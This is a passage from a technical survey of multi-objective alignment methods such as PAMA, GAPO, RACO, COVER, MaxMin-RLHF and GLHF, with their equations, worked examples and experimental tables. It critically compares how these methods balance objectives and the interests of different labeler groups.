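He and Maghsudi's method, PAMA, avoids computing separate gradients. In PPO, an objective's gradient is its advantage multiplied by a factor that all the objectives share. The length of the combined gradient is therefore at most the size of the combined advantage times the size of the shared factor. PAMA minimizes the part that depends on the weights:

$$\min_{c}\Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i\ge 0,\;\;\sum_i c_i = 1.$$

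This convex problem has a closed-form solution. The best combined advantage is the number closest to zero between the smallest and the largest $A_i$. It equals the smallest advantage if all are positive, and zero if their signs differ. The computation grows linearly with the number of objectives.

PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero beforehand. Applied to one token at a time, these two rules reinforce a token with advantages of 2 and 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, and ignore a token with advantages of 2 and −1. The model then learns only from tokens that do better than expected on every objective. The proof of convergence treats the policy as a single probability, so the gradients all lie along one line. This leaves out most of the ways gradients can conflict in a large network.

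He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters. The baselines were MORLHF and MGDA-UB, a version of MGDA that needs less computation. The length reward favours longer replies.

| Model | Reward | MGDA-UB | MORLHF | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125M | Positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2, 125M | Length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| Llama-2, 7B | Harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
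| Llama-2, 7B | Length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

PAMA dominated both baselines on the smallest model. With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), it raised both humour and length, while MORLHF raised mainly length. He and Maghsudi also describe the 7B result as a success on both objectives, but PAMA had the lowest length reward, so it reached a different trade-off rather than dominating the baselines. Results for the two larger models come from one random seed each, compared with eight for the smallest.

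The version of MGDA-UB compared with PAMA solves the same problem but uses ordinary PPO advantages. PAMA's lead therefore comes from discarding negative advantages, not from how it chooses weights.

### GAPO: rescaling the gradients

MGDA gives more weight to objectives with short gradients. If $g_1$ in the example shrinks to (0.1, 0), perhaps because the first objective is nearly finished, its weight rises to 94% and the step length falls from 0.45 to 0.08, which slows progress on the other objective.

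*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ before solving MGDA's problem. With $p=1$, the shortened gradient becomes (1, 0) again and the direction returns to (0.2, 0.4). The objectives then gain 0.02 and 0.20, in proportion to the lengths of their gradients before the division. GAPO uses only the gradients of the network's last layer to save memory.

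They trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. These are the scores on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, from the same reward models that guided training.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| PPO on helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| PPO on harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 |

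Both versions of GAPO dominate MGDA. GPT-4o, as a separate judge, clearly preferred the version with $p=1$ to the one with $p=2$.

A variant called P-GAPO accepts a preference vector $\lambda$. It scales every gradient to length 1 and adds them with the weights $\lambda_i$, without solving MGDA's optimization problem. In the two-gradient example, P-GAPO with weights (0.8, 0.2) takes the step that makes the second objective worse. Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO with MORLHF at four preference vectors. P-GAPO generally did better when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and MORLHF did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8.

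P-GAPO also has a theoretical problem when there are two objectives. At a trade-off point on the front, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so after both are scaled to length 1, they cancel only if the weights are equal. At weights of (0.6, 0.4), exact updates would keep moving along the front until the first objective reached its maximum, just as they would at (0.8, 0.2). The preference vector would then set the direction and speed of this movement but not where it ends, and the spread of the measured front would depend on noise and on when training stopped.

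### RACO: conflicts between preference losses

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply the gradient approach to DPO, so their method, RACO, needs no reward models. Each objective has its own labels and its own DPO loss. RACO adapts an existing method, conflict-averse gradient descent:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each loss and the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
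2. Find the convex combination of the gradients that most helps the objective gaining least from $g_0$.
3. Reduce any coefficient in this combination that exceeds the user's weight $w_i$.
4. Rescale the result to length $c\|g_0\|$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, add it to $g_0$ and take a step that lowers the losses.

The two-gradient example also applies here if its numbers stand for reductions in loss. At weights of (0.8, 0.2), the correction points entirely along $g_2$. With $c=0.4$, the first objective gains 0.51 and the second barely changes. With $c=0.8$, they gain 0.34 and 0.28.

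Step 3 is meant to stop the correction from favouring an objective the user cares little about. It has no effect in this example, because step 4 restores the length of what remains. It matters when the correction mixes both gradients. For instance, it turns coefficients of (0.3, 0.7) into (0.3, 0.2), which shifts the correction towards the preferred objective. In Chen and colleagues' ablation, step 3 helped most at weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

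The RACO experiments used Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained at five preference vectors. On Reddit summaries, where the objectives were quality and brevity, RACO had the outermost Pareto front. DPO loss weighting and AMoPO, another method without reward models, generally improved the objective with the larger weight at the other's expense, while RACO improved both.

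That test measured how strongly the model favoured the preferred summary in each labelled pair. The two labels conflicted in 60% of the training pairs. The two scores for a conflicting pair always add up to 1, so a rise in both averages must come from pairs where the labels agree.

GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's replies to safety questions with those of the two baselines for each of four models. RACO won more than half the time in all eight comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, and in five of the eight when the weights were equal.

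Chen and colleagues prove that RACO's limit points are stationary points of the weighted DPO loss, which plain loss weighting also converges to. RACO's better fronts must therefore come from reaching different stationary points or from making more progress in a limited number of steps. They did not compare RACO with MODPO's own loss.

### When one objective improves at another's expense

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Yining Lu and Meng Jiang, first published in February 2026) tests how common the underlying problem is. The paper counts an objective as affected by interference if it falls from its peak by more than a noise threshold and 15% of its range while another objective improves.

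They compared nine rules for combining objectives. Five work on rewards: a fixed weighted sum, a Lagrangian method with constraints, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, PAMA and dynamic reward weighting. The other four use separate gradients or losses: MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO. The nine models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, SmolLM, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families. Six datasets covered mathematics, instruction following, code, safety and summarization.

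The main experiments used MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with equal starting weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness. The clarity objective rewarded replies that showed their steps and marked the answer, and the conciseness objective rewarded replies shorter than the average of all training replies so far.

Lu and Jiang tested ten methods, including their own, COVER, on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective harmed each time. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of weighting rule. Eighteen of the runs with interference were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the fixed weighted sum on Qwen3 1.7B. Larger models differed in the same way. With dynamic weighting, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5 7B but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3 8B.

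To check that ordinary instability wasn't responsible, they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on accuracy alone. Its accuracy ended at 0.535, down 0.059 from its peak. When they trained it on a weighted sum of all three objectives, accuracy ended at 0.359, down 0.141 from its peak.

Two details affect how far these results generalize. The gradients of the objectives rarely pointed in opposing directions, so the conflict that MGDA is designed to resolve was mostly absent. MGDA had the largest fall in accuracy on Qwen2.5 1.5B, at 0.42. The conciseness reward also becomes harder to earn as replies get shorter, because they lower the average that later replies must beat. Under the weighted sum, Qwen2.5 1.5B's replies shrank from 989 tokens to about 113. A fixed length limit might have caused less interference.

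### When an objective improves to first order

Lu and Jiang derive a condition for a single small update. Let $s(x,y)$ be the combined score. An ideal update with step size $\eta$ multiplies each reply's probability by $\exp(\eta\, s(x,y))$ and normalizes, which is the formula for $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ with the current policy as the reference. Expanding objective $i$'s average score in $\eta$ gives

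$$J_i(\pi^+) - J_i(\pi) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}(r_i, s)\big] + O(\eta^2).$$

To first order, an objective improves if replies with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on that objective. If the combined score is a weighted sum $\sum_j w_j r_j$, its covariance with the score on objective $i$ is $\sum_j w_j\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_j)$.

Suppose that, across a model's replies, accuracy has a variance of 0.04, conciseness has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.05. At equal weights, accuracy's covariance with the weighted total is $0.5\times 0.04 - 0.5\times 0.05 = -0.005$, so accuracy falls while conciseness rises. Raising accuracy's weight to 0.6 changes this covariance to +0.004, and both objectives improve.

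The condition predicted some declines and missed others. On an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts, and its score fell. On MATH-500, accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts but still fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang attribute the missed decline to the condition describing only one update. Another possible reason is that the ideal update changes each prompt's probabilities separately, while real training changes parameters shared by all prompts.

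Training on the combined score is guaranteed to converge if certain conditions hold. It can stall if the model gives the best reply little probability, or if the gradients from different tokens cancel. These conditions might explain why models differ, but checking them on a modern language model takes too much compute.

### The covariance controller

COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting) turns the first-order condition into a rule for the weights.

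1. After each update, measure the covariance between each objective's reward and the advantage weight that training gave each reply.
2. Keep a moving average $\bar c_i$ of this covariance and compare it with a target $c_i^*$.
3. If $\bar c_i$ is below the target, raise the logarithm of objective $i$'s weight in proportion to the shortfall. Otherwise leave the weight alone.

The controller never lowers a weight, although an objective's share of the total weight falls when other weights rise. If every covariance meets its target, COVER is an ordinary weighted sum. It adds negligible overhead because it needs no separate gradients.

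The results depended on the target. The table shows Qwen2.5 1.5B on MATH-500, averaged over three seeds.

| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
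| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

In the last three rows, where the target was 0.20 or more, accuracy's covariance never reached the target, so the controller raised the weight on accuracy at every step. In effect, COVER followed a schedule that steadily moved weight towards accuracy, and conciseness got worse as a result. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective at the expense of another rather than improving both.

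When the objectives already improved together, COVER only matched the weighted sum. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, COVER scored 0.830 for accuracy and 0.932 for conciseness, compared with 0.848 and 0.884 for the weighted sum. Both scored 1.000 for clarity.

COVER helped most when an objective declined slowly. On programming problems, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864. It couldn't stop a sudden collapse in summarization, where coverage of the reference summary fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without it. On Qwen2.5 7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but the 0.40 target that worked best on the small model made training unstable.

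### Comparison with a tuned weighted sum

A weighted sum with carefully chosen weights is the obvious alternative to an adaptive rule. In multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that such a sum matched the specialized optimizers on language and vision tasks, and warned that earlier studies had tuned their baselines too little. But finding those weights took a compute-intensive grid search. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that even a plain sum of losses matched or beat complex optimizers once they added standard regularization.

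The closest test for language models comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *When Rewards Disagree*. Their method, GRAB, solves MGDA's problem on standardized rewards within each group of replies, which adds less than 0.002% to the running time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos and compared GRAB with thoroughly hand-tuned fixed weights. GRAB achieved competitive accuracy with 13% to 39% fewer tokens and no search for weights. This supports using adaptive weights to get a good compromise without that search, but not to get higher accuracy. When only two rewards vary, GRAB always weights them equally, because standardized reward vectors have equal length. It can adapt only when three or more vary, and these experiments used four rewards.

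Other comparisons use weaker baselines. SAW weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so rewards that still vary more relative to their mean count for more. In tool calling, it raised accuracy over equal weights by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across two model sizes and two algorithms. The mean depends on where a reward's zero lies, so SAW has the same problem with learned rewards as nonlinear rules do. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a model to judge other models' outputs and raises the weight of rewards that are far from a target score. It also reports better results than with fixed weights.

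COVER's test against fixed weights used the instruction-following data. It includes the average weights from COVER's own run, held constant throughout training.

| Weights on helpfulness, instructions, conciseness | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| (0.34, 0.35, 0.31), COVER's average | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
| (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
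| (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

No row dominates another, though the last fixed setting nearly dominates the one above it. Lu and Jiang point out that COVER followed instructions best, even compared with a run fixed at its own average weights, and conclude that the timing of the weight changes matters. But none of the fixed settings put more than 35% of the weight on following instructions, and someone tuning for that objective would try higher weights first.

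A comparison at equal compute would also have to count the tuning that adaptive rules need. Chen and colleagues tried several values of $c$ for each model family and settled on 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8. COVER's best target differed between the 1.5B and 7B models. A rule that works without a search could replace several training runs when the aim is one good compromise. To produce a whole front, however, P-GAPO and RACO need a run for each preference vector, as MORLHF does, so they help only if each run gives a better model. The published results don't show that adaptive rules beat a tuned weighted sum at the same total budget.

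### Which trade-off did training choose?

A fixed weight vector at least records the priorities the developer chose. MGDA takes no preferences from the developer, and COVER can start with equal weights and end with 74% of the weight on accuracy. COVER's average weights don't describe its trade-off either, since holding them constant during training gave different scores. To explain the trade-off, a developer would have to publish the weighting rule, its targets and the history of the weights.

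Methods that accept a preference vector can also depart from it. In the two-gradient example, a user sets RACO's weights to (0.8, 0.2). With $c=0.8$, the correction adds so much of the second gradient that RACO takes the same step as a weighted sum with weights of about (0.51, 0.49).

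## Maximizing the outcome of the worst-off group

With adaptive weights, the final trade-off depends on how training unfolds. The max-min objective instead sets it in advance by an ethical principle, which is to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes this principle from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Each objective $J_i(\pi)$ is the average reward that group $i$ gets from a shared policy $\pi$.

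Ordinary RLHF also combines the groups' preferences, but nobody chooses how. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors optimizes an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. Max-min at least makes the rule explicit, so people can debate it.

### What pooling costs a minority

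Suppose 80% of the labels come from a group that prefers reply A to reply B 90% of the time, and the rest come from a group that prefers A 10% of the time. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels learns the average rate, $0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.1 = 0.74$. This average is 0.16 away from the majority's rate and 0.64 away from the minority's. Each group's error equals the difference between the two groups' rates, 0.8, times the share of labels that came from the other group.

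Chakraborty and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $\eta_u$ be group $u$'s share of the labels, and let $\epsilon$ measure how distinct its preferences are. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. With more, it is the amount by which group $u$ is further from some group $j$ than any other group is. If rewards are linear in features of length at most $D$, the parameters $\phi^*$ fitted to pooled labels and the parameters $\phi_u^*$ fitted to group $u$ alone satisfy

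$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

The minimum mismatch grows with the group's distinctness and shrinks as its share rises. A second theorem carries this over to the language model. It concerns the alignment gap, which is how much better group $u$ would do with a model trained only on its own reward. The lower bound on this gap is also proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$. (The proof sketch goes through the squared mismatch, which would give $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$ instead. That bound is weaker but moves in the same direction.)

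Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward, but a max-min model also has an alignment gap, because no shared model can give two groups that want different models what their own models would. The theorem shows that pooling disadvantages distinct minorities, but it doesn't establish whether max-min divides the shortfall fairly.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

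The developer chooses the number of groups but doesn't need to know who belongs to which.

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each labeler to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that labeler's choices.
3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons from its assigned labelers, and return to step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Estimate the average reward each group gets from the current policy, and find the group with the lowest.
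5. Update the policy with PPO on that group's reward minus the KL penalty, and return to step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between guessing hidden memberships and refitting the models that depend on them.

### The evidence for MaxMin-RLHF

The first test used GPT-2 to write film reviews. The majority group, which supplied 80% of the preference data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. A review can easily be both, so this test gives little evidence about cases where satisfying one group means doing worse for another.

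The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating labelers from written descriptions of their preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of labelers between one pair of groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of labelers | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
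| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss had already happened at a 2:1 ratio, where the reward model did slightly worse than chance. The majority gained only a few points in return.

They then trained language models for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B, using 50 prompts.

| Pair and group | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, 1:1 | One reward, 10:1 |
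|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Pair 1, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Pair 2, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Pair 2, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Pair 3, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF was trained on data from equal numbers of labelers in both groups, and only the 1:1 baseline did the same. Its lead over the 10:1 baseline therefore reflects both the max-min rule and the more balanced data. Averaged over the three B groups, that lead is 11.8 points, and balancing the labels alone accounts for 7.5 of them.

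MaxMin-RLHF beats the 1:1 baseline in every row, by 2.9 points on average. But with 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate near 50% is $\sqrt{0.25/50}$, or about 7 points, so a 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. Even if the six rows amounted to 300 independent judgements per method, the standard error of the average lead would be about 4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The reward-model accuracies are better evidence, but they show the harm of unbalanced pooling, and a developer could also reduce that harm by collecting or weighting the labels more evenly.

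### The weighted sum behind max-min

Max-min looks like a rejection of weighted sums, but its optimum is the optimum of a weighted sum. The lowest of several scores is also their smallest possible weighted average, because an adversary choosing the weights would put everything on the lowest score. Let $\mathbf{J}$ count reward only, with the KL penalty subtracted once. Then

$$\max_\pi \Big[\min_i J_i(\pi) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big] = \max_\pi \min_{\mathbf{w}} \Big[\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J}(\pi) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

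The expression on the right is linear in $\mathbf{w}$ and concave in $\pi$, so by the minimax theorem, we can swap the maximum and minimum. For fixed weights, the inner problem is then the familiar one, with solution $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ and value $\beta$ times the average of $\log Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)$ over prompts. The max-min policy is therefore $\pi_{\mathbf{w}^*}$, where $\mathbf{w}^*$ is the least favorable weight vector, the one that minimizes this value.

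The slope of this value with respect to $w_i$ is $J_i(\pi_{\mathbf{w}})$. At the minimum, every group with positive weight must therefore have the same score, and any group with zero weight must score at least as high. A max-min solution can still leave room for those better-off groups to gain without lowering any other group's score.

Maximizing the worst-off group's score can lower the mean score. Suppose one reply scores (1, 0) for two equally large groups, another scores (0, 0.5), and there is no KL penalty. If the policy gives the first reply with probability $p$, the groups get $p$ and $0.5(1-p)$ on average. Max-min makes these equal at $p = 1/3$, where both groups get 1/3. The least favorable weights are (1/3, 2/3), under which both replies have a weighted sum of 1/3. With equal weights, the best policy always gives the first reply, so the groups get 1 and 0. Compared with that policy,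 max-min raises the second group's score from 0 to 1/3, but lowers the first group's from 1 to 1/3 and the mean from 1/2 to 1/3.

Every mixture of the two replies scores the same at weights (1/3, 2/3), and a KL penalty again breaks the tie. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the least favorable weights move to about (0.29, 0.71), and the same one-third mixture becomes the only optimum.

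The duality also explains how MaxMin-RLHF can work while serving one group at a time, because each group's share of the updates acts as its weight. In the example, raising $p$ helps the first group twice as fast as it hurts the second. With the same step size for both groups, the policy settles only if the second group gets twice as many updates as the first, or two thirds of the total.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the same result during decoding. Its method, RMOD, samples several candidate continuations from the reference policy and estimates the final reward of each on every objective. It then searches for the least favorable weights and picks the candidate with the highest weighted value. In tests with up to ten objectives, RMOD achieved higher worst-case rewards than its baselines without needing a preference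 vector. Because it finds new weights at each step, it protects the weakest objective within each reply, whereas MaxMin-RLHF protects the group that does worst on average over all prompts.

### A worst-group loss for DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, brought the max-min idea to DPO. They abbreviate their method as GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of that name, and the DPO version is called GR-DPO. The prompt includes the name of the group, and training solves

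$$\min_\pi \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g), \qquad \alpha_g\ge 0,\;\; \sum_g\alpha_g = 1.$$

After each training example, the algorithm multiplies the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step proportional to the group's new weight. The weight update and the gradient step both correct for the size of the group's dataset. If only the last layer of the network is trained, the error in the worst-group loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

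The main experiment trained Gemma 2B on answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA. Each country's most popular answer counted as preferred to another answer chosen at random. Over five random seeds, a version of the method with a squared loss did better on the worst-off country than training with the same loss but no group weights. The method raised the weights of the countries whose preferences the model had ranked poorly before this stage of training.

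Since the policy receives the group's name as input, it can answer each country differently. The group weights would then make no difference to an unrestricted model, as with DPO loss weighting on separate prompts. Ramesh and colleagues use this in one of their proofs, where the robust and ordinary optima coincide. Their method therefore helps groups that are harder to learn or have less data, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between groups that have to share a reply. They also say it offers little advantage when the groups are equally large and equally difficult.

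A high loss is also an unreliable sign of neglect. If a group's members split 60/40 on each pair, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90/10. The worst-group rule keeps adding weight to the first group although the model has nothing left to learn from it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) adds that a group with less than the largest loss can still be far above the lowest loss it could reach, and the rule gives it no weight.

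### When one group dictates

Max-min has the same weakness when applied to rewards, because a hard-to-please group can largely determine the shared policy. Suppose the second group's favorite in the two-reply example scores $c$ instead of 0.5. The two groups' expected scores are equal when the policy gives the first reply with probability $c/(1+c)$.

| Second group's score for its favorite | How often the policy gives that reply | Score of each group |
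|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.05 |

In the last row, the first group gives up 0.95 so that the second can gain 0.05. The highest possible mean is 0.5 in every row.

An egalitarian could accept prioritizing the lowest-scoring group if low scores reflected real hardship. But low scores can also come from the reward model's units or its arbitrary zero, which comparisons don't determine. Noisy labels can also keep a group's score low. Under Bradley-Terry, a group that agrees 60% of the time on a pair gets a reward gap of 0.4, while one that agrees 90% of the time gets 2.2. If every group's reward starts from zero at the reference policy, the noisy group's score can hardly rise, so the group stays at the bottom and training continues to prioritize it. This happens regardless of the group's size, because max-min gives a group of ten people the same priority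 as a group of ten million.

Groups could also exploit the rule on purpose. If they report scores directly, the second group in the example can raise the frequency of its favorite reply from 67% to 95% by reporting a score of 0.05 instead of 0.5. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed defense for pairwise labels, a learner called the Median-of-MLEs, which is approximately strategyproof, meaning that labelers can gain little by misreporting. The paper also treats utilitarian, strategyproof and harm-bounded alignment as different optimization problems over the same set of possible impacts on people, so protection from manipulation and protection from harm are separate requirements.

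### Judging each group against its own best

One reply to the problem of dictatorship is to measure how much of its own best outcome each group receives. Brodkey and colleagues use a ratio called distortion:

$$\text{Dist}_k(\pi) = \frac{\text{welfare of group } k \text{ under its best fixed lottery}}{\text{welfare of group } k \text{ under } \pi}.$$

A group's welfare is the average utility of its members, and a lottery is a probability distribution over replies. A distortion of 1.25 means the group gets 80% of the welfare its best lottery would give it. In the example, an even mixture gives each group half the welfare of its own best lottery, so the distortion is 2 for any $c$. The second group can no longer gain influence by scaling down all its scores.

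Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, GLHF, gives users different lotteries according to the groups they belong to, instead of one lottery for everyone. Each group could have its own learning problem if the groups didn't overlap. Because they do, GLHF keeps a lottery and a weight for every group, and a user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of their lotteries. Each user supplies one comparison, which GLHF uses to update all of that user's groups.

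Comparisons limit what any such method can guarantee, since they reveal only part of how strongly people feel. Let $\kappa$ measure how reliably people choose the option with the higher utility, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. With enough data, GLHF's distortion for every group is at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\kappa+1}{e^\kappa-1},$$

which is 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$ and 2.07 at $\kappa = 4$. No algorithm can guarantee less in the worst case. The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members agree, and the bound approaches 1 if they share a favorite that the KL limit allows.

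One experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the role of 16 personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Nash learning from human feedback, one of the baselines, looks for a single lottery that no other lottery beats in pairwise comparisons across the whole population.

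| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee experiment, both methods that learned one lottery for everyone left the worst-off group with a higher distortion than a random choice did. They raised the population's welfare but lowered that of several subgroups. This is good evidence, based on real people's ratings, that optimizing for everyone together can harm particular groups. But the experiments involved choosing among four or six fixed options, and no language model was trained. GLHF also improves on the baselines by serving people differently, so a developer can't use its results to decide how to divide the losses when everyone must get the same reply.

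### Rules between the mean and the minimum

Developers who want a shared policy can also choose a less extreme rule. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a parameter that trades worst-group performance for average performance, and leave its tuning to future work. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe a rule from Park and colleagues that combines the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ of $N$ groups as

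$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(\mathbf{r}) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\alpha r_i}\right).$$

It approaches the mean as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and the minimum as $\alpha$ goes to $-\infty$. Brodkey and colleagues mention two other approaches. Latham and Moharrami maximize the population's welfare subject to a floor for protected groups, and Kim and colleagues represent groups with different favorites in proportion to their size.

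The table applies these ideas to the original example, where the groups are equally large and the replies have average scores of (1, 0) and (0, 0.5).

| Rule | Probability of the first reply | First group | Second group | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| $\alpha = -1$ | 80% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Floor of 0.2 for the second group | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| $\alpha = -2$ | 56% | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
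| Proportional to group size | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| $\alpha = -5$ | 43% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The proportional rule handles an extreme group best. If the second group scored even its favorite reply at only 0.05, the policy would still give each reply half the time. But the rule offers a small minority little protection, since a group with 5% of the population would get its favorite only 5% of the time. A floor protects small groups too, as long as someone can say what level is acceptable. But if a group scored its favorite at 0.05, no policy could meet a floor of 0.2.

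### Minimum, average and adaptive weights compared

APPA, proposed by Srewa and colleagues, gives every group some weight at every step, and more to groups that have done badly. It tracks a moving average $h_g$ of each group's reward and sets the group's weight in proportion to $\exp((1-h_g)/0.1)$. If two groups average 0.8 and 0.6, the second gets 88% of the weight. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, APPA switches to a plain average. The groups' preference data can stay private because the server sends out replies and each group returns only its scores.

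The experiments compared APPA with averaging the groups' rewards and with taking their minimum. The models had to predict how groups answer survey questions, either as a probability for each option or as a ranking. GlobalOpinionQA compares countries, and OpinionQA compares demographic groups within the United States. The table gives the score of the worst-off group for the two larger models.

| Task and model | Before RL | Average | Minimum | APPA |
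|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, probabilities, Gemma 2B | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Global, probabilities, Llama 3B | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| US, probabilities, Gemma 2B | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| US, probabilities, Llama 3B | 0.601 | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.841 |
| Global, rankings, Gemma 2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Global, rankings, Llama 3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
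| US, rankings, Gemma 2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US, rankings, Llama 3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |

APPA beat both alternatives in seven of the eight rows. In three rows, using the minimum left the worst-off group with a lower score than averaging did, even though the minimum is meant to protect that group. Two of those differences are tiny. A likely reason for the third is that the minimum applies to each reply separately, while the table reports the lowest of the groups' average scores. If two groups score (0.9, 0.1) on one question and (0.1, 0.9) on the next, the minimum is 0.1 both times, although each group averages 0.5.

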